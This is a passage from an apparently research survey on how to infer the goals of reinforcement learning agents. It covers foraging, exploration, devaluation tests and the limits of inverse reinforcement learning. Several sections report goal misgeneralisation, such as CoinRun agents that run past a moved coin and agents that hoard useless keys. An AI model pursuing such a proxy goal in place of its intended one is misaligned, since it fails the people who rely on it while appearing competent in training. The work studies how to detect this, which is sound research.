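|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 989 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| 86 | 1,731 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| 115 | 2,050 | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| 150 | 2,331 | 11.7 | 9.3 |

With 50 steps of travel, the forager does best to leave after 86 steps, when the patch's yield has fallen to the overall average of 12.7 units a step. With 100 steps of travel, it should stay for 115 steps, because moving to another patch takes more time.

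*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) is an early test of whether trained agents follow this rule. The researchers trained 12 model-free agents in a simple three-dimensional world with two patches. The reward in a patch fell at the same rate as in the example, and the patch darkened as it ran down. Each patch refilled when the agent entered the other. The agents left a patch after 122 steps on average and stayed about 10 steps longer for every extra metre between the patches. Animals also stay longer when patches are further apart, as the theorem predicts.

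The agents nevertheless stayed an average of 15.8 steps too long by the theorem's standard. Discounting accounts for nearly all of the excess. The theorem counts a reward now and a reward 60 steps away equally, but training gave the later one less weight, which makes the current patch more attractive. When Wispinski and colleagues recalculated the best leaving time using each agent's own discount rate, the average excess fell to 0.9 steps, with a standard error of 2.8. The agents still left slightly early in some environments and slightly late in others.

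The agents' leaving times are better evidence about their goals than the patch-choice regression. Maximising the long-run rate of reward and maximising discounted reward predict different leaving times, and the agents' behaviour fits discounted reward. Wispinski and colleagues also trained agents with four different discount factors, and those that gave future reward more weight came closer to the theorem's undiscounted optimum. But an agent could produce these leaving times without representing discounted reward. The agents were able to see the patch darken, so they might have followed a rule such as "leave at a certain shade, and wait for a darker one if the other patch is far away". Training on discounted reward would favour that rule if it produced good leaving times.

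Wispinski and colleagues then examined the recurrent layer of one agent in detail, and found similar results in several others. In some units, activity climbed after the agent entered a patch, and climbed faster on visits that turned out to be short. Neurons in the cingulate cortex of monkeys behave similarly during foraging. The activity in both the agent and the monkeys fits a mechanism in which evidence for leaving builds up until it reaches a threshold. When the patches were further apart, activity had to climb further before departure in both, but it also climbed more slowly in the monkeys. Wispinski and colleagues caution that neither the agents nor the animals necessarily use this mechanism. Their caution seems right, because any signal that tracks how soon the agent will leave would climb faster before an early departure, whether or not it causes the departure.

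The more recent *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) links good foraging to having a predictive model, or world model. It compared three agents in a two-dimensional foraging task with the same rate of decay. DreamerV2, a predecessor of Dreamer-v3, trains its policy on sequences it generates with its world model, while PPO and R2D2 are model-free. DreamerV2 left patches close to the theorem's optimal time, though usually a little late. PPO was far from optimal. It stayed longest where the patches were closest together, which is where it should have left soonest, and it meandered between patches. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task.

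Fonseca and colleagues conclude that efficient patch-leaving comes from the ability to anticipate, and not from reward maximisation alone. If they were right, near-optimal foraging would be a sign that an agent has a world model. But the model-free agents of 2022 also came close to the optimum, once discounting was taken into account, after about 120 million training steps. Fonseca and colleagues trained theirs for 1.5 million steps, ran each algorithm three times and didn't tune the settings. ForageWorld's PPO agents, which trained for 3 billion steps, walk directly between patches, so model-free agents don't always meander. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the more likely explanation is that a world model helps an agent learn to forage well sooner.

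Fonseca and colleagues also decoded DreamerV2's imagined sequences into pictures, in which the patch darkens and the layout stays roughly correct. This is good evidence that the model learned how patches run down, but weaker evidence that the agent plans its departures, because DreamerV2 uses imagined sequences to train its policy and doesn't need to generate them when it acts.

The marginal value theorem can't serve as a benchmark for ForageWorld. Agents there earn reward for keeping their levels above half, not for eating quickly, so a well-fed agent may lose nothing by leaving a full patch to find water. Agents must also balance four needs and avoid predators, so we have no comparably simple optimum to judge them against.

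### Exploration without a goal of exploring

An agent can explore thoroughly without having a goal of learning about its surroundings, so the widening loops in ForageWorld are not enough to show that the agents there have one. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens in single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, where the agent receives a target state, such as a location in a maze, but no reward and no bonus for novelty.

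The agent learns a vector $\psi(s)$ for each state $s$. Training makes the vectors of states that follow one another similar and pushes those of unrelated states apart. If $g$ is the target, the similarity $\psi(s)^\top\psi(g)$ measures how much a state resembles it. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how well training aligns these vectors, the agent in effect maximises

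$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_t)^\top \psi(g)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The similarity to the target works like a reward that nobody wrote.

At the start of training, every place's vector is nearly identical to the target's. When the agent passes through an area without finding the target, training makes that area's vectors less similar to the target's. Unvisited areas' vectors are still similar to the target's, so the agent goes there next. Once it finds the target, training makes the vectors along the successful path more similar to the target's, and the agent starts to repeat that path. An observer who saw only the early movements might reasonably say that the agent was looking for new places.

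Interventions on the vectors are evidence against this description. In a maze with four rooms, Bastankhah and colleagues fixed the vectors of a small area to match the target's. The agent kept visiting this area, and often detoured through it even when it went on to reach the real target. An agent whose goal was to see new places should have stopped returning after a few visits. When the researchers instead gave a whole room the opposite of the target's vector, the agent avoided that room and took another route. The agent also explored the maze when its target was a random vector that corresponded to no real place.

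A simplified version of the agent explored in the same way, using a table with a vector for each state and no neural network. With a table of separate similarity scores in place of the vectors, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The compact vectors therefore seem to matter more for this kind of exploration than the neural network does.

ForageWorld's agents can't be exploring by quite the same mechanism. The contrastive agent explores because training keeps changing its vectors, but ForageWorld's agents explore a new arena with their weights frozen, so their exploration must depend on their hidden state and what they see. Bastankhah and colleagues also studied only tasks with a target state, not reward maximisation in general. Still, their result shows that orderly exploration is poor evidence that an agent has a goal of exploring.

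An agent with a built-in drive to explore may still explore poorly. *Neurobehavior of exploring AI agents* tested Plan2Explore, an agent designed with an intrinsic motivation to explore, in a virtual version of a labyrinth used with mice. It explored far less efficiently than the mice did. An observer who judged only by efficiency could conclude that an agent designed to explore is less motivated to do so than one that covers new ground only because it is looking for something else.

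The ForageWorld logs contain the food and water levels and positions needed to work out when agents explore, which could help explain why they do it. If they explore mainly to find their next meal or drink, they should explore more when they are short of food or water and know of no patch nearby. If they explore to learn the layout, they should also explore when they are well supplied, and explore less as the unseen part of the arena shrinks. This comparison can't fully separate the two explanations, because an agent that has seen more of the arena usually also knows more places to eat.

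## Testing goals by changing the environment

ForageWorld's agents learn the layout of an arena and find food in it at the same time, so records of their movements can't easily show which of the two they are after. An experimenter can pull such explanations apart by changing the world. The method is to write down two candidate goals, find a situation in which they predict different behaviour, and put the agent in it. If $b$ is the behaviour and $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the candidates, Bayes' rule gives

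$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid b)}{P(G_2 \mid b)} = \frac{P(b \mid G_1)}{P(b \mid G_2)} \times \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}.$$

When $G_1$ and $G_2$ predict the same behaviour, their likelihood ratio is 1, so even a million more episodes don't change the odds between them. Suppose that in a new situation $G_1$ predicts a left turn with probability 0.9 and $G_2$ with probability 0.1. A single left turn multiplies the odds in favour of $G_1$ by 9, and left turns in three separate trials multiply them by 729.

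### A coin that moves

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The levels vary, so memorising one route doesn't help. But in every level, an agent that tries to get the coin earns the same reward as one that tries to reach the right-hand end.

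In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated these two goals by moving the coin. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents generally ignored the coin and navigated competently to the end of the level.

Counting coins alone could make an agent that ignores the coin look like one that seeks it but often fails to reach it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with the same amount of training, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent included to show how often an agent picks up the coin in passing. The replication suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and continued to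 the right past it. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as their baseline, and their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that baseline implied, so the agents may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

In training the coin always stood next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with levels whose end wall the agent could walk through. The agent reached that wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right. The critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to these values. The policy and the critic had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, even though the policy learns from the critic's predictions. ForageWorld's logs also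 include the critic's output, and this result is a good reason not to infer an agent's goals from that output.

How much the training levels need to vary seems to depend on the task. In Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment, agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found that spreading the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and these agents kept going to the corner when the cheese moved. Even when training placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

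Keys and Chests, a third environment from the same study, is closer to foraging. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth picking up every key. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed their reward. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

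Collecting keys was a useful subgoal in the training mazes, so the agents' behaviour there could not have shown whether they would stop once they had enough. The same question applies to a language model that picks up a key in a room without a door. Agents in ForageWorld might also keep returning to food patches after this stops being useful, and testing them in an arena with plenty of food everywhere would show whether they do.

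### Which goal will an agent carry over?

CoinRun compares one pair of goals at a time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared many pairs systematically. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents trained on one object, others on one object and then another. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, and separately counted the episodes in which it reached neither.

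Training had never required these agents to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so they might have behaved erratically. In fact, giving each object a single score $s$ for each agent predicted their choices well, using the rule

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. One would expect preferences this consistent from an agent with goals, but a network that simply steers more strongly towards some shapes than others would produce them too.

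Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained agents to reach a yellow line, then tested them in a maze where they had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both studies used convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, so a tester can't assume that a given kind of network will always rely on the same feature.

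Goals from the first stage of training also survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the target's features until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, the ring already has a value of 2 because it is red, so training adds only 1 to "red" and 1 to "ring". This leaves "red" at 3, "cross" at 2 and "ring" at 1, so the agent should prefer a black cross to a black ring, even though it trained on the ring more recently.

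Brown and Young fitted the full model to agents with one stage of training, and it then predicted the preferences of agents with two. They caution that a version that ignores the order of the stages did nearly as well, and that each agent had only one random seed. If early goals do persist, they might explain why ForageWorld's agents return to their starting point. Early in training, these agents stayed near it and waited for food, and a preference for that place could have outlasted the strategy. The comparison is loose, however, because ForageWorld's reward never changed during training.

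### Preventing a wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically how an agent can still pursue a proxy goal after ordinary training. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly in that level can lose a substantial amount of the intended reward. Suppose the total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy.

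For example, if 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average can't rule it out. If 90 per cent of levels are distinguishing after deployment, and the agent can lose more than 0.8 in each by pursuing the proxy, it can lose more than 0.72 on average. The theorem shows only that training could produce such an agent. Whether it does depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

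Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the most reward the agent could have got in a level and the reward it gets. An adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent can see the whole level, a perfect policy has no regret in any level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, including levels it meets only after deployment. The guarantee is looser when the agent sees only part of the world, as in ForageWorld, because even the best policy then has some regret.

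In grid-world experiments, ordinary training on random levels led to goal misgeneralisation, while regret-based training methods were more robust. The regret-based methods still failed in some cases, though the more advanced ones failed less. The approach assumes that the designer can train on levels that distinguish between goals and that the reward function is correct on those levels.

An adversary of this kind could find revealing situations that no researcher had thought of. But it only searches for situations where the agent loses reward, so it can miss emergent goals that barely reduce reward. For example, a ForageWorld agent that makes a few unnecessary trips to its starting point but stays well fed will have low regret.

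### Making the food worthless

Outcome devaluation, psychologists' standard test for habits, leaves the food where it is but makes the animal value it less. *Predictive representations* (2024) traces the method to experiments such as those of Adams and Dickinson in 1981. The experimenter takes a rat trained to press a lever for food, then either makes the food a cause of illness or lets the rat eat its fill. The final test delivers no food, so a rat that presses less must have combined the fact that pressing brings food with the fact that the food is no longer worth having. Rats with extensive training often keep pressing, unlike those with moderate training.

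*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) gives a second criterion, which is that a goal-directed animal changes its behaviour when the link between action and outcome changes. In contingency degradation, the test associated with this criterion, the food stays as good as ever but the experimenter starts to give some away. The measure is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press}).$$

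If a rat gets food after 10 per cent of its presses and never gets food without pressing, $\Delta P$ is 0.1. Giving free food in 10 per cent of the intervals without a press reduces $\Delta P$ to zero. A rat that presses in order to get food should then press less, because pressing no longer makes food more likely.

Researchers seem rarely to have run either test on deep reinforcement learning agents, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues ran neither. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation test for machines but have not carried it out. They would train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, then make one outcome worthless and test both copies without feedback. If long practice creates habits that override goals, only the copy trained at length should keep working for the worthless outcome.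 If the agent has a weak record of which action brings which outcome, both copies should keep working for it. Schulz and Scheuber warn that an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so behaviour alone rules out few explanations. They also report that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people through extra training, and failed each time.

ForageWorld's agents could pass or fail a devaluation test. *Predictive representations* describes an influential theory that identifies goal-directed control with model-based learning and habits with model-free learning. PPO is model-free, so on that theory agents trained with it should fail. But *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that newer accounts link habits to repetition rather than to model-free learning. A recurrent agent might also learn, through model-free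 training, to record a food's effects in its hidden state and act on them later in the episode.

### A devaluation test for ForageWorld

Setting the reward for food to zero would not change a trained ForageWorld agent's behaviour, because the agent never observes its reward and its weights no longer change. Filling its food gauge might not distinguish a goal from a habit, because it would also remove the hunger that could be triggering the habit. A better test would use two kinds of food, so that the experimenter could devalue one while the agent stayed hungry.

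Suppose ForageWorld had brown and white cows that were equally nourishing in training and lived in separate patches. A trained agent explores a new arena until it has eaten at patches of both kinds. When it is about equally far from a brown patch and a white one, with neither in view, the experimenter builds a wall around it and places cows of both colours inside. Moving the agent to a separate pen instead would upset its record of its own position. Eating a white cow now lowers the agent's health. The experimenter then removes every cow from the arena, waits until the agent is hungry, opens the wall and records where it goes. A control group goes through the same steps with harmless white cows.

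| What the agent does | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Heads for brown patches more than the control group does | It remembers which food is where and uses what it has just learned about that food. Hunger alone can't explain the difference. |
| Refuses white cows inside the wall but heads for both patches equally | It learned that white cows are harmful but doesn't use this to choose a route. This would fit a habit, or a memory of patches without their type of food. |
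| Keeps eating white cows inside the wall | It never learned that they had become harmful, so the test shows nothing about its goals. |
| Heads for neither patch | Low health may have stopped it foraging altogether, or it may have lost track of both patches. |

The third result is the most likely for agents like the current ones, which have never encountered a food whose effects changed. Training could include episodes in which either kind of cow turns harmful, much as Craftax's potions change their effects between episodes. But training would then directly reward avoiding harmful patches, so a stricter final test would use a kind of devaluation not used in training, such as white cows that do no harm but no longer relieve hunger.

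The contingency test is easier to build. The experimenter would let the agent find some patches, then scatter the same number of cows evenly over the arena, so that returning to an old patch no longer made a meal more likely. An agent that returns to patches in order to eat should gradually stop doing so. Since it would also meet cows along the way, the experimenter should compare its behaviour at moments when it is equally hungry and sees no food. If it kept returning, it might be acting out of habit, or it might have had too little experience of the new arrangement to notice the change.

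### Retraining an agent or testing it as it is

The ForageWorld study included one altered world that bears on the agents' goals, in which agents could not damage predators. These agents did about as well as the standard ones, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the main strategy agents learn is to evade predators rather than fight them.

However, these agents were trained in the altered world from the start, so the experiment shows that training can produce a successful agent without combat, but not whether the standard agents rely on combat.

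These two questions can have very different answers, as CoinRun shows. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level runs past the coin when it is moved. An agent retrained with some coins in random places goes for the coin. A researcher who ran only the second experiment might conclude that CoinRun agents pursue coins, which would be wrong about the first agent.

To find out what the standard ForageWorld agents rely on to survive predators, one could freeze their weights and make their attacks harmless only during the test. If they lived as long as before, that would be direct evidence that they rely on evasion. If they died sooner, one could check the logs to see whether they had stood and attacked predators they couldn't kill. The first encounter with a predator would be worth analysing separately, because even an agent with frozen weights can adapt within an episode through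 its hidden state.

Retraining agents is a better way to find out why they make swords than testing a frozen agent. A frozen agent would probably keep making swords whatever their use had been, because it cannot know in advance that they have stopped working. But if agents trained from scratch without the ability to do damage still made swords, usefulness in combat could not be the reason.

### Wrong guesses and plain incapacity

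These tests can only separate goals that somebody has thought of. The wall that agents could walk through ruled out "go to the wall", but CoinRun's character always starts on the left, so "go right" and "get away from the start" still predict the same behaviour. Starting the agent in the middle of a level could separate these two, but somebody might then think of another goal that fits the results. There are also theorems on how much any series of such experiments can identify.

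An agent may also fail a test because it lacks an ability, not because it has a different goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a readable decision tree as an agent in a room where the lava and the goal never moved. The tree showed, before any test, that the agent had not learned the general task. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. It may only have learned a route. Getting stuck doesn't show that it was competently pursuing another goal, although the study presents the result as detecting goal misgeneralisation.

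Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to tell whether an agent is seeking a goal or only reacting to what is in front of it. They compare how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seeking policies with how probable it is under a mixture of simple reactive policies. On a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking, while a path that mostly wandered at random had a probability of 0.0674. Simple rules, not trained agents, generated these paths, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires low reward, but they don't formally define "low", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

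In a world as large as ForageWorld, it is more practical to test separately whether an agent can find its way back to a patch. For example, before concluding that an agent has no interest in brown patches, an experimenter could check that it can return to one when brown cows are the only food it has eaten in that arena.

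## Formal limits on inferring goals from behaviour

Moving the coin or devaluing the food distinguishes between goals that somebody has already thought of. Inverse reinforcement learning is the more general problem of working out which goals an agent could be pursuing, given everything it does. The task is to start from a policy and find a reward function that the policy serves, which may not be the one the designers used in training.

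### Many rewards, one behaviour

The inverse problem has many answers, even for an observer who knows the whole policy and can assume that the agent is perfectly competent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem of Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that characterises every reward function a policy could be serving. Let $R$ list the reward for each state, $P_a$ give the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, $P_\pi$ give the same for the policy's own choices, and $\gamma$ be the discount factor. The policy is optimal for $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

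$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state, which is the discounted reward the agent will collect from there. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero and every policy satisfies the condition, so any behaviour the observer sees is consistent with an agent that has no goal. Multiplying $R$ by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, also leaves behaviour unchanged, but this only changes the units.

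Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, changes the reward more drastically. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward $r$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Each step adds a term that the next step cancels, so over a whole episode

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

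The total reward changes by an amount that depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

An agent starts in the left square of a three-square corridor, with food in the right square. It can step left, step right or stay, and the episode ends when it reaches the food. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent walks straight to the food. "Wants food" gives a reward of 1 for reaching the food, and "wants to reach the end" gives a reward of 1 for reaching the last square. Since the food is always in the last square, the two reward functions are identical. Shaping produces other candidate reward functions. Setting $\Phi$ to 0.5 in the middle square and 0 elsewhere rewards progress along the corridor. Setting it to 2 in the middle square instead rewards reaching the middle and penalises reaching the food.

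| Move | Reward for the food (or the end) | Reward for progress | Reward for the middle, penalty for the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to middle | 0 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| Middle to left | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Middle to right | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| *Discounted total for walking straight to the food* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *Discounted total for stopping in the middle for good* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

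An agent with the rewards in the last column loses 1 when it steps onto the food. It steps onto the food anyway, because staying in the middle would lose it 0.2 per step, a discounted total of 2. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent that wants the food.

The same difficulty applies to ForageWorld's agents. Let $\Phi$ be higher the closer a hungry agent is to a patch it knows. Shaping then turns a reward for being fed into one that also rewards approaching patches, and both rewards rank all policies identically. If the agents act optimally, we can't tell from their behaviour whether they approach patches only to eat or also value approaching them for its own sake.

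Skalse and Abate (2022) determined the extent of this ambiguity in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two reward functions rank all policies in an environment in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of shaping, positive scaling, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For instance, if an action leads to a cow half the time, a reward of 1 with the cow and 0 without it gives the same ranking as a reward of 0.5 either way.

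### Letting the observer choose the environments

An observer can learn much more about an agent's goals by designing new environments and watching the same agent in each. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square $x$, sometimes passing through a square $y$ on the way. The agent may care only about $x$, or it may like $y$ too. The observer can find out by adding walls that put $y$ off the route, and can measure how much the agent values each square by lengthening the route to $x$ until the agent settles for $y$.

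They then prove that an observer with complete control over the environment needs few experiments. To find the agent's favourite state, the observer repeatedly pairs off the remaining candidates and lets the agent choose within each pair, which halves the number of candidates each time. The same procedure finds its least favourite. For every other state $s$, the observer offers a choice between staying in $s$ and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If the agent is indifferent at $\alpha = 0.3$, then $s$ is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The observer can find the indifference point for all states at once by repeatedly halving the range of possible $\alpha$ for each state. In a world with as many squares as ForageWorld, 9,216, and a reward that depended only on the square, about 35 experiments would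 determine every value to within a hundredth.

The assumptions are much harder to meet than the required number of experiments. An action must be able to send the agent anywhere, and the observer must see what the agent would do in every state, including those it never visits. The agent must also act optimally in each new environment immediately. A ForageWorld agent put in a world where steps led to distant squares would probably choose poor actions at first, and the calculation would treat those mistakes as evidence of its preferences.

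Amin and Singh also assume that reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. Shaping usually produces rewards that depend on the move as well. If those count as possible goals, no choice of environments can distinguish a shaped reward from the original, because the shaping terms cancel wherever the moves lead. No experiment can rule out the zero reward either, so their definition of success does not require the observer to detect an agent that has no goal.

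An observer with more realistic control over the environment learns more slowly. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in 10 × 10 mazes where the observer could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Their best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. They therefore proposed choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and proved that this greedy strategy needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible one.

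*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives another positive result, for agents that trade some reward for randomness in their actions. An observer can recover such an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it pursue that reward in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. Using two discount factors would generally mean training two agents, which might not acquire the same emergent goal.

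### Goals and mistakes

Real agents make mistakes, and an observer has to decide which actions those are. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and bias. The pair fits the agent if $p(R)$ is the agent's policy. For any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit.

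A natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, where simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces it. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest pairs are useless. In the corridor they would include these:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always walks right, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that maximises its immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does;
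- a planner that minimises its immediate reward, with a penalty of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does.

Each of these explanations is barely longer than a description of the policy itself. A sensible account, such as an agent that wants food but is impatient, has to specify both the behaviour and which parts of it are errors. Reversing the signs of the reward function and the planner in that account gives an agent that hates food and is completely incompetent at avoiding it. The reversal adds only about two minus signs to the program and predicts the same behaviour in every environment, so no behavioural experiment could distinguish the two accounts.

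The proof covers the useless pairs and the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are longer. They support this with evidence about people, such as the many biases psychologists have catalogued and the disagreement between cultures over what is rational. A small network's errors might be easier to describe than a person's.

The reversed reading also matters less for the study of emergent goals than for the problem that prompted the paper, which is how a machine can infer human preferences in order to satisfy them. A machine that got the sign of those preferences wrong would do terrible harm. A researcher who wants to predict where an agent will go loses nothing by ignoring the reversed reading, and defining an emergent goal as something the agent works towards already excludes it. That definition makes an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call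 normative, because it concerns what counts as rational and no observation can supply it. Dennett also makes a normative assumption when he begins by treating the system as rational.

In practice, researchers assume a definite rule that links reward to behaviour. Skalse and Abate examined what happens when that rule is wrong. The strictest rule makes the agent optimal. A looser one, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely:

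$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. The optimality rule tolerates no error. The Boltzmann rule still yields a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the real agent takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. To get the full ranking of policies right, the observer can be wrong about $\beta$ but nothing else.

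Nearly all such rules fail if the observer has the wrong discount factor or misunderstands how the environment works. Suppose the agent in the corridor has a discount factor of 0.5, but an observer assumes 0.9 and chooses the reward in the table's last column. An agent with that reward and a discount factor of 0.5 would stop in the middle, because standing there for ever brings a total discounted penalty of only 0.4, while stepping onto the food brings a penalty of 1. Wispinski and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by using each foraging agent's own discount rate.

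Skalse and Abate expected in 2022 that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct answer. But their later analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), suggests that very mild errors in the assumed rule can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no realistic model of behaviour will be completely free of error. ForageWorld's researchers know the discount factor and the rules of the world because they set both. But they don't know how the network falls short of optimal behaviour, and each assumption about this could imply a different goal.

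### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Someone who only wants to predict an agent may not need to know its exact goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how far an agent's behaviour in one environment determines its choices in another. They make three assumptions that help the observer: the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever was best according to that model, the observer knows what the agent is maximising, and the model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the original environment. They make no claim about the agent's internal workings.

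In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The observer wants to know which treatment it would choose if a second drug gave every patient healthy blood pressure. In the original data, 40 per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure without the second drug.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure, good outcome | 20% | 40% |
| Healthy blood pressure, bad outcome | 20% | 0% |
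| Other blood pressure, so outcome with the second drug unknown | 60% | 60% |
| Rate of good outcomes the AI might expect with the second drug | 20–80% | 40–100% |

The AI might expect treatment 1 to do better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match the data exactly. In one, treatment 1 succeeds 80 per cent of the time with the second drug and treatment 0 only 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds 40 per cent of the time with that drug and treatment 0 succeeds 80 per cent. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so can't predict which treatment it would choose.

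Their theorem gives the general condition. In a simple case, suppose the new situation already held in a fraction $p$ of the original data, and that in those cases decision $d$ succeeded at rate $q_d$ and decision $d^*$ at rate $q_{d^*}$. The agent's expected advantage from choosing $d$ over $d^*$ is then at least

$$p\,(q_d - q_{d^*}) - (1-p).$$

The observer can rule out $d^*$ only if the bound is positive for some alternative $d$. Even if $d$ always succeeded and $d^*$ always failed, $p$ would have to exceed one half. In CoinRun's training levels the coin was always at the end, so $p$ is zero for a moved coin. The bound is then −1, and the observer can't rule out anything.

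Data from several altered environments and knowledge of the causal structure both tighten the bounds. The bounds loosen if the AI's beliefs may differ slightly from the data, which lowers the worst cases in the medical example from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, they can't rule out any decision.

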